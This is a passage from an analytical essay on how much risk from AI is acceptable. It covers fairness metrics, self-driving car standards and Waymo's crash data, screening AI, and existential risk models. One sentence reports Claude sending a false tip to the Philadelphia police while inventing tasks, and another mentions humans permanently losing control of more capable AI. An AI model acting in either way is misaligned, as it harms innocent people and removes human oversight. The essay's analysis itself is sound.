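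A cost-benefit analyst who counts only misses would approve it, because there are 20 fewer. An ex post contractualist who uses numbers to break ties would also approve it, which is a difficulty for that version of contractualism. Endörfer notes that contractualists can also count objections to being treated in a certain way, whatever the consequences. An ex post contractualist could then argue that the minority has a complaint against the hospital for disregarding them.

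The minority's case is especially strong because the hospital could keep human readers for them and use the AI for everyone else. It would then miss 10 + 60 = 70 cancers, fewer than either the AI or the readers would miss alone, and neither group would be worse off than before. The hospital would still have to pay people to read 10,000 scans a year, down from 100,000.

This works only if the hospital can tell in advance who belongs to the group. If the AI has trouble with a rare type of tumour that nobody can predict, the hospital cannot send those patients to a human reader. The patients do not know they belong to the group either, so nobody can object beforehand.

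### Consent and compensation

Many risks are fair if the people who bear them agree to them. A hospital that uses AI to read medical images could tell each patient the AI's miss rate for people like her and offer a human reader to anyone who prefers one. If the wait for a human is not much longer, a patient who chooses the AI has little reason to complain if it misses something.

Consent is much less useful when a risk affects people who have no dealings with whoever creates it, because residents cannot have a veto over every driver or large engineering project. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to in a fair negotiation. But what they would agree to depends on how they decide under uncertainty, and Hansson sees no single method that all of them would use.

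People also sometimes treat staying in a place as consent to its risks. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) rejects this for people who lived there before the hazard arrived, because they never chose it. On this view, even a newcomer who knows about the danger may take over the previous owner's right to object. By the same reasoning, people who keep walking down their own street after the police install a face-recognition camera have not consented to it.

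Compensation is the usual substitute when people bear a risk without sharing in the benefit. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm to falling debris. In the example, ten million people live as Jeb does, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, thinks air travel is permissible if airlines take due care and anyone who gets hurt has a claim to compensation.

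Endörfer agrees that Jeb should get compensation, but argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why it should cover the whole injury. Suppose $1 million would be fair compensation for losing an arm. Beforehand, each person can object to a one in a million chance of that loss, for which fair compensation is $1. The airlines could give everybody a dollar and tell Jeb that they have already paid him. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

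One possible reply is that ten million payments of $1 cost the same as ten payments of $1 million, and nearly everyone would prefer the insurance to the dollar, so full compensation would also be better for each person ex ante. This reply is fairly good, but it bases Jeb's claim on what people would have preferred beforehand, when the natural basis is that he has lost an arm. Ex post contractualists can appeal to the lost arm directly. Compensation also makes their version of contractualism less restrictive, because a victim who gets enough of it may no longer have a stronger objection than the passengers.

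With AI, it may be impossible to know whom to compensate. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 people get leukaemia, and the chemical causes about five of those cases, but nobody can tell which five. Similarly, once the hospital stops using human readers, it will be unable to tell which 30 of the AI's 80 misses the human readers would have caught. Asking a doctor to look at the old scans is not a fair test, because she already knows there is a tumour to find.

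The hospital could compensate all 80 patients, though the human readers would have missed 50 of their cancers too. That seems better than making each patient prove that a human would have caught her cancer, which hardly any could do. But money is a poor substitute for an early diagnosis, and it comes too late for a patient who has died. A promise to pay is therefore a weak reason for imposing a risk that the hospital could cheaply avoid.

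### Unequal error rates

The AI misses 20% of the minority's cancers and under 7% of everyone else's. The natural demand for equal rates makes more sense as a reason to improve the AI for the minority than as a rule. It is a bad rule on its own because the hospital could satisfy it by making the AI miss 20% of everyone's cancers, which would raise the total missed from 80 to 200 and help nobody.

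Miss rates are also only one of several measures of fairness. Healthy patients care about the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy people the AI flags. Patients with a flagged scan, and their doctors, care about how often a flag is right. It seems fair for all three figures to be the same for every group, but this is almost never possible when one group has more cancer than another.

Take a different AI, which reads the scans of patients who already have symptoms. It misses 10% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups:

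| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with cancer | 200 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 healthy patients | 90 of 900 healthy patients |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

A flag is much less reliable in group B, simply because more of its patients are healthy. To make flags right 69% of the time there too, while still finding 90 cancers, the AI would have to limit false alarms to 40 among the 900 healthy patients, or 4.4%. Healthy people in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B.

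The general proof takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that has cancer, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *v* the share of flags that are right. The AI correctly flags p(1 − m) of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p)f, so

v = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

and, rearranging,

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For an AI that finds any cancers, two groups with the same *m* and *v* but different *p* must also have different *f*, unless the AI never raises a false alarm.

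Chouldechova (2017) published this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. These claims could both be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the Black defendants.

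Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and the choice should depend on what each mistake does to people. In a hospital, a false alarm usually leads to some worry and another test, while a missed cancer can kill, so equally low miss rates should probably come first. In a court, a false alarm can keep a person in jail for a crime he would never have committed, which is a strong reason to put false-alarm rates first.

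The proof applies only when the condition is more common in one group than in another, so it is a poor excuse in many of the cases where people might use it. In the hospital's screening programme, 1% of the minority have cancer, the same rate as everyone else. The proof therefore does not prevent the AI from doing equally well for both groups, and its maker would have to explain the minority's 20% miss rate in some other way, probably by admitting that it collected too few of their scans.

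## Comparison with human performance

If a hospital's AI misses 80 cancers a year and its human readers miss 100, many people would accept the AI on those two numbers alone. They would argue that society already accepts the harm humans cause in a task, so it should accept a machine that causes no more. Companies and engineers use this argument most often for self-driving cars, where the evidence is also best.

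### Whether people accept the harm that humans do

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. People probably do tolerate that record, but that doesn't make it acceptable. A headline in Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar "way too low". The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites a target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, so the government does not endorse the present toll either.

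Some of the harm that human drivers cause comes from illegal conduct, such as drunk driving. A carmaker that includes drunk drivers' crashes in the human record is therefore comparing its cars partly with driving that society already treats as unacceptable.

People accept some risks from other people for reasons that don't apply to machines. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, imagines a fleet that drives exactly as well as the average 18-year-old. Americans let 18-year-olds drive partly because they soon improve and most other drivers are safer. A city full of cars that drove like 18-year-olds and never improved could be more dangerous than cities are now.

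The argument doesn't need the claim that people accept the present harm. If a machine replaces a human and does less harm, that is an improvement, however bad things were before. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this version of the argument to a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. The German car industry calls this a "positive risk balance". A positive risk balance is a good reason to switch to the machine, but a hospital that switches should still ask whether it could cheaply prevent some of the 80 misses.

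Comparing deaths per mile assumes that people use the machine as much as they used the human. If robotaxis halve the deaths per mile but cheap rides double the miles, just as many people die. Koopman therefore wants regulators to look at deaths per head of population as well as deaths per mile, and to count it against robotaxis if they draw passengers away from safer public transport.

### Which baseline to use

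Suppose the hospital's best reader would miss only 60 of the 1,000 cancers. The AI would then be more accurate than the average reader but less accurate than the best one. However, the best reader cannot read 100,000 scans a year, so the hospital cannot replace its staff with her. To predict how the AI will affect patients, the hospital should compare it with whoever would otherwise read the scans. A clinic with no readers would otherwise miss all 1,000 cancers, so it should compare the AI's misses with that number.

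A higher baseline makes sense for judging whether the machine does its job properly. A patient whose obvious tumour is missed will not be satisfied to hear that a tired doctor might have missed it too.

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB alongside Britain's ALARP rule.

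GAMAB becomes stricter as technology improves. The hospital's first AI may miss up to 100 cancers, but once an AI that misses 80 is in use, its successor may miss no more than 80. If the hospital kept comparing each new AI with its old human readers, it could replace the first AI with one that missed 99.

GAMAB is also more permissive because it compares only overall performance. A new train may be worse in a fire if it is sufficiently better in a collision. Similarly, an AI that doubles the number of cancers missed in a minority group passes if it misses fewer in total. Unlike ALARP, GAMAB does not require a cheap improvement once the new system has matched the old one.

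### The British, UN and Chinese standards for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. In its draft principles of June 2026, the government proposes to require only that the vehicles be as safe as such drivers.

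This standard is higher than that of the average driver. According to the consultation, the average includes people who have the skill to drive well but don't always take care, and people who are drunk, impaired or distracted. Under the draft, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules.

The draft describes careful and competent driving mainly as behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. It sets no numerical target, because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically significant results and crash risk varies between types of road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training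 programme for driving examiners.

The government reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for humans, because an examiner can partly judge from someone's good habits in a driving test how they will cope elsewhere. It is less certain for a learned system, which might drive well for an hour and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The Act's second aim provides a partial check, because the government must report each year on how the vehicles perform.

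On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft quoted in the British consultation gives the standard, as a general concept, as "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

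The UN standard sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. Manufacturers instead submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A proposed change to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it interprets "competent and careful". The manufacturer could use data on a reference group of drivers, a list of behaviours, or both, with no method presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different levels of safety.

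China announced a mandatory standard for automated driving on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive human driver". The standard covers both cars that need a human ready to take over and cars that don't. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that a government industrial plan from September sets a higher goal, that automated vehicles should be substantially safer than human drivers. Cars do not have to meet that goal to be allowed on the road.

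### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the US robotaxi company, has the longest driverless record that anyone can check. The main independent study is *Rise of the machines*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. It compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of all human drivers in the same four cities, excluding freeways. Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

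Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its baseline is also all human drivers on similar local roads, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |
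| Waymo | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The expected numbers and Waymo's own counts follow from the published rates and percentages. The intervals are rough calculations that treat the crashes as independent and the human rates as exact, so they account for random variation in the number of crashes but not for possible errors in the human baseline.

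The human baseline could be wrong. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which an average human would have had two or three crashes.

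Empty cars also lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. The reduction in injuries is real, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes, mostly Waymo's, involved a car with no passengers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

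None of this seems large enough to reverse the result. The 82% reduction means that careful, sober drivers would need to have less than 18% of the average driver's injury crashes per mile to do better than Waymo. Nobody knows their rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The hospital's AI has a much smaller margin, and any group of readers that missed 21% fewer cancers than average would do better than it.

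American drivers average about one death per 74 million miles, so they would average only three or four over the whole distance Waymo has driven. Koopman writes that no company yet has enough data to draw a credible conclusion about deaths.

### What a single net figure leaves out

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept that self-driving cars should do no more harm than human drivers. They argue that this is not enough, and think the comparison is harder to make than companies admit.

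A new robotaxi on city streets in good weather is not comparable with the average American car, which is 12 years old and is sometimes driven in snow or by someone who is drunk. The type of road alone can matter a great deal. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

A new car's other safety features can also make a bad computer driver look safer than it is. Suppose human drivers in older cars cause 100 deaths, and automatic emergency braking would cut this to 80. A computer driver in a car with the same braking system causes 90. It looks 10% safer than the humans, but human drivers would cause fewer deaths in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis which found that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off.

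Insurance data suggest that newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The newer cars evidently helped their human drivers, who had about 20% fewer claims than average.

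Koopman and Widen also object to transfers of risk from one group to another, as when a new car kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such transfer between the main groups of road users. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human baseline, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The published totals don't separate smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off school buses.

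They also object to excusing conduct that would be negligent in a human. If a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, the company may point out that its fleet has halved the death rate. A human driver who had saved many lives couldn't use that as a defence for killing someone.

Running a red light is negligent driving even when the car belongs to a fleet that saves lives, but it doesn't follow that the fleet should be off the road. Koopman and Widen propose that regulators could license such a fleet while courts still hold the manufacturer responsible for any crash that results. They would accept a "vanishingly small" amount of negligent driving rather than require zero.

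A company should not leave crashes out of its record because the other driver was at fault. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason and get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, but are never legally at fault. Koopman and Widen want companies to have lower crash rates than human drivers, both for crashes their vehicles cause and for all crashes. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, and IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones.

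Jang's work shows why companies' own accounts of blame for crashes need checking. It used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on the operators' descriptions. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The model classified it that way in only seven of them, probably because its output followed the operators' framing.

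The last objection is that a system can cause fewer deaths than human drivers and still have clusters of avoidable failures. Koopman imagines that all American cars become automated and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He thinks the public would rightly reject this despite the lower death toll.

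In the example, children bear all the remaining risk, and the failure also looks easy to fix, since somebody could surely program the cars to stop near schools. If a fix is available, the manufacturer should make it, and nobody has to choose between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 dead people of all ages. If no fix were possible, the choice would be much harder, and returning to human driving would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Most real clusters of failures are fixable, so a good net figure is a poor reason to leave them alone.

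Koopman proposes several minimum requirements for self-driving cars, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. These include being no worse overall than comparable human-driven cars, not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, and following the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. Once the cars meet all the requirements, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

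### The cost of waiting

Every additional requirement can delay self-driving cars, and delay can also lead to deaths. Koopman and Widen summarise a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves as arguing that self-driving cars should be used as soon as they are even 10% safer than human drivers. If the whole American fleet switched to self-driving cars at once, a 10% improvement would save about 4,000 lives a year, so waiting five years for something better would lead to 20,000 more deaths.

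Early fleets are too small for a modest safety improvement to save many lives. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, a death rate 10% below the American average would have saved about a third of one life. The argument for deploying quickly therefore depends at first mostly on what companies learn from driving, and on the hope that this will make the cars much safer. Koopman and Widen object that early deployment exposes today's road users to extra risk for the sake of future benefits that may not come. Their objection is strongest when the early cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and much weaker if the cars can be shown to be 10% safer already.

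The reply is much stronger once a system has a good record. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. If that difference held in a new city, officials who kept out a fleet that would drive 50 million miles a year would be accepting about 155 extra injury crashes annually, and they would need to point to a specific danger to justify that.

The British government does not demand more than careful and competent driving, partly because it expects a stricter standard to slow down approval and postpone the safety benefits. This reason is only partly convincing, because a stricter standard would not necessarily keep out a system that is already far better than human drivers. It would mostly delay weaker systems, which would also have saved fewer people. The government also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that testers could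 measure, which is a better reason.

### Millions of copies of one driver

Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently of each other, as when one falls asleep at the wheel. Cars that run the same software can all fail at once, after a bad update or in a situation that the software has not learnt to handle. Koopman and Widen give a power cut that turns off the traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network as examples of such situations.

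A comparison of averages does not show this. Suppose that a fleet has *n* cars, each with a probability *p* of a serious crash in a year, and that the correlation between any two cars' crashes is *ρ*. The variance of the total number of crashes is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If each of a million cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash each year, the fleet averages 100 serious crashes a year. If the cars fail independently, the standard deviation is 10, so nearly every year has between 70 and 130 crashes. If the correlation between any two cars' failures (*ρ*) is just 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316. The average is still 100, but there may be many years with few crashes and an occasional year with several hundred or more.

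Correlation also makes a good record less informative. A citywide power cut tests the software only once, however many cars are on the road. By the same 95% rule that testers use for any clean record, a fleet that has come through ten power cuts without serious harm could still have as much as a 26% chance of serious harm in the next one. Millions of uneventful miles between power cuts do not reduce that figure. The confidence intervals for Waymo have the same weakness, because they assume that crashes are independent.

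Shared software lets a company correct a mistake in every car at once, which no one can do for human drivers. The size of this great advantage depends on whether the company notices the mistake before it does much damage and whether the correction introduces a new mistake.

If one doctor overlooks a tumour, another may catch it at the patient's next screening or when she gets a second opinion. If every hospital uses the same AI, these later checks may well miss it too. An AI that misses 80 cancers could therefore do more lasting harm than human readers who miss 100, because other doctors may later find some of those 100.

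### Doctors with and without AI

The hospital has compared an AI working alone with doctors working alone. Many hospitals have a third option, a doctor who uses the AI, which may perform best of the three.

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that reported its detection results in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women. Radiologists working without it, usually two to each scan, found 262 among about as many women. This is good evidence for giving radiologists AI, but not for replacing them, because no group in the trial had an AI reading all the scans alone. If anything, the result raises the standard for replacing them, since an AI working alone would have to be compared with radiologists who use AI.

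A doctor with AI does not automatically get the best of both. Of the invented hospital's 1,000 cancers, both the AI and the human readers miss 50, only the AI finds another 50, and only the humans find another 30. Suppose that a doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. She wrongly dismisses a share *d* of the 50 cancers that only the AI finds. She also relies on the AI too much, and so overlooks a share *s* of the 30 that she would have found without it. If she gets the rest right, the number of missed cancers is

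50 + 50d + 30s

If the doctor dismisses a fifth of the first group and overlooks half of the second, she misses 75, slightly fewer than the AI misses alone. If she gets half of each group wrong, she misses 90, and patients would be better off if the AI decided alone. To find out which is true, the hospital has to test the doctor and the AI together, under the time pressure of an ordinary working day, because testing them separately can't settle it.

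Whether an AI passes can depend on whether it is compared with doctors who use AI or doctors who don't. If doctors miss 75 cases with AI and more than 80 without it, replacing them with an AI that misses 80 would reduce missed cases at a hospital that has no AI and increase them at one whose doctors already use it. A company that wants to sell an AI to replace doctors has a reason to compare it with doctors who have no AI.

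### Tasks that no human does

Some AI systems do things that no person has ever done, such as choosing which posts a billion people see each day, so there is no human error rate to compare them with. A human editor might make fewer mistakes per post, but no group of editors could choose posts for that many people every day.

People can sometimes compare an AI system's behaviour with a careful human's even when they have no human failure rate to compare. Nobody knows how often human workers would send the police false tips while inventing tasks on random webpages, because nobody employs people to do that. But a careful person clearly would not have sent the tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. The standard of a careful and competent human can therefore be useful well beyond driving, if people can imagine a human in the machine's position.

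Even that is difficult for the system that ranks posts. GAMAB would require each new version to do at least as well overall as the last, which would stop things from getting worse. But it gives no guidance on the first version, and if that version was harmful, every later one could be equally harmful and still pass. The alternative may also be to have no such system, in which case its harms have to be compared with the loss of whatever good it does. A human baseline cannot settle that comparison, so people have to rely on numerical limits, costs and benefits, or fairness to those exposed.

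## Failures that are catastrophic or cannot be undone

A hospital whose AI misses 80 cancers a year can count the misses, compensate the patients and change the system. Nobody could do any of this if an AI system helped someone release a virus that killed everyone. The same may be true if people permanently lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Writers on AI call these existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of another disaster from which humanity could never recover.

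Most standards for ordinary failures depend on something that human extinction would destroy. Fairness to victims often depends on compensating them, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A comparison with humans needs a record of past failures, but people will only ever see a record without an extinction, because nobody would survive to see one. A disaster that killed millions would leave survivors who could learn from it, but nobody would choose to accept those deaths in order to learn.

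That leaves expert judgement, which can fail badly. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed one ingredient, lithium-7, would stay inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers knew far more about their bomb than anyone knows about how a future AI system will behave.

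### Kent's argument about particle colliders

In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this, one group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

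The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought this was not nearly low enough. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper he first circulated in 2000, multiplies the figure by the six billion people then alive and gets 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent then works out what limit would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste:

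1. British policy does not accept a risk above one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year of an event that would kill about five people.
2. Killing *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as killing one.
3. Six billion people is about a billion times as many as five.
4. The risk of killing everyone should therefore be at least a billion times smaller, or below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent thinks the limit should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, because people reasonably dislike risking very large losses. Counting future people would lower it further. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ of them. That is ten million times as many as are alive now, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

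Kent's result depends mostly on the second step, which in effect turns the British limit on individual risk into a limit on societal risk and extends it in proportion from five deaths to six billion. The British figure limits individual risk within the most exposed group, so it would allow a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Extending it seems reasonable, since few people would say that the later deaths matter less than the first five. But the result is only as exact as its starting point. The exposed group can number a few hundred, and starting from 300 people instead of five would give a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

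The bigger problem is that nobody can show a risk is this small. By the rule testers use for clean records, showing a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ a year would take 3 × 10¹⁵ years without a disaster, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. A theoretical argument can support a lower figure than a clean record can, but the argument may be wrong. Suppose one argument in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is one in a million. Even if the other arguments are sound, the overall risk is then at least 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100,000 times too high.

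Kent accepts that the true risk from the collider may well be zero, because the physicists had calculated an upper bound, not an estimate. He thinks more research could have lowered that bound a great deal. He also wants people to agree on limits on acceptable risk before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. The history he recounts supports this. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

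Some physicists preferred to compare the collider's risk with that of an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity, which hits the Earth with a probability of perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. They suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than that. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

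The figures in the debate about AI are far larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month. That is about 11% a year, which is more than 100 trillion times Kent's limit. The group proposes such a high cap because it thinks the alternative could be much worse. In its worked example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of disaster.

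Even 1% a month may be hard to guarantee. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must stay under a cap close to this one without falling more than a year behind schedule, since a rival might then overtake it. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. This takes about 17 of the 30 available months, using all the company's computing power. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both conditions, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Gan also finds that a plan meeting both conditions can still leave an 8% chance of catastrophe.

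### The precautionary principle and maximin

When nobody can estimate a risk, people often suggest erring on the side of caution. The precautionary principle makes this a rule. In the weak form that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it doesn't specify how much to spend on precautions.

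The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, if a government bans an AI that designs drugs because it might also design poisons, the ban creates a risk that patients will die without the drugs, so the strong form forbids the ban as well. An earlier article, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, notes that the strong form does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible.

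Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong form makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. This answers Sunstein fairly well as long as a company can meet the burden of proof, as a drug company can by running trials. An AI company could not prove that its risk of causing extinction is below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

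Maximin is a more exact rule for the same purpose. People using it compare the worst result each option could have and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them but can lead to absurd choices. For example, people using maximin would reject an AI that was certain to save 1,000 lives a year if it also had a one in a trillion chance of causing an accident that kills 2,000. Maximin also can't settle the choice when both building an AI and not building it could end in extinction, say because the AI might have stopped a deadly pandemic, since the worst results are equally bad.

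Defenders of the precautionary principle therefore restrict it. They usually exclude far-fetched scenarios, though how plausible a threat must be is still disputed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply the principle only under the conditions John Rawls set out for maximin. People must have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives must have outcomes they could hardly accept, and they must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any such version captures what people mean by precaution, and suggests that precautionary practices vary too much to rank from weak to strong.

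Gardiner's conditions are still useful for AI because they show where people disagree. Most people would grant that the probabilities are unreliable and that extinction is unacceptable. The third condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is much more doubtful, because they might care a great deal if advanced AI could cure most diseases.

Reasoning from worst cases also carries a political risk, because anyone can name one. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups cite speculative existential risks and a race against China to justify adopting military AI under weaker safety standards than older weapons had to meet.

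### Jones's model of growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

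yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side starts at 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 0.10, so society should start. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to money, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good money can make a life.

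| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 0.12, and society should never use the AI, whichever γ is right. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The choice between accepting a one-in-three risk that everyone dies and accepting no risk can therefore depend on a difference that nobody can measure.

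A second version of the model assumes a single risk at the start and that AI can improve health. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, and only 7.1% for infinite wealth. If AI also halved the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. In the model, extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money, and they are easier to weigh against the chance of dying.

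Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of people dying, so he agrees with Kent that harm should grow at least in proportion to the number of deaths. Their limits still differ by a factor of trillions, mainly because they treat the benefits differently. Kent makes the acceptable risk a billion times smaller because a billion times as many people would die, but he leaves the benefit the same size. That is reasonable for a physics experiment, but if AI gave each of eight billion people a longer and richer life, the benefit would also grow with the number of people.

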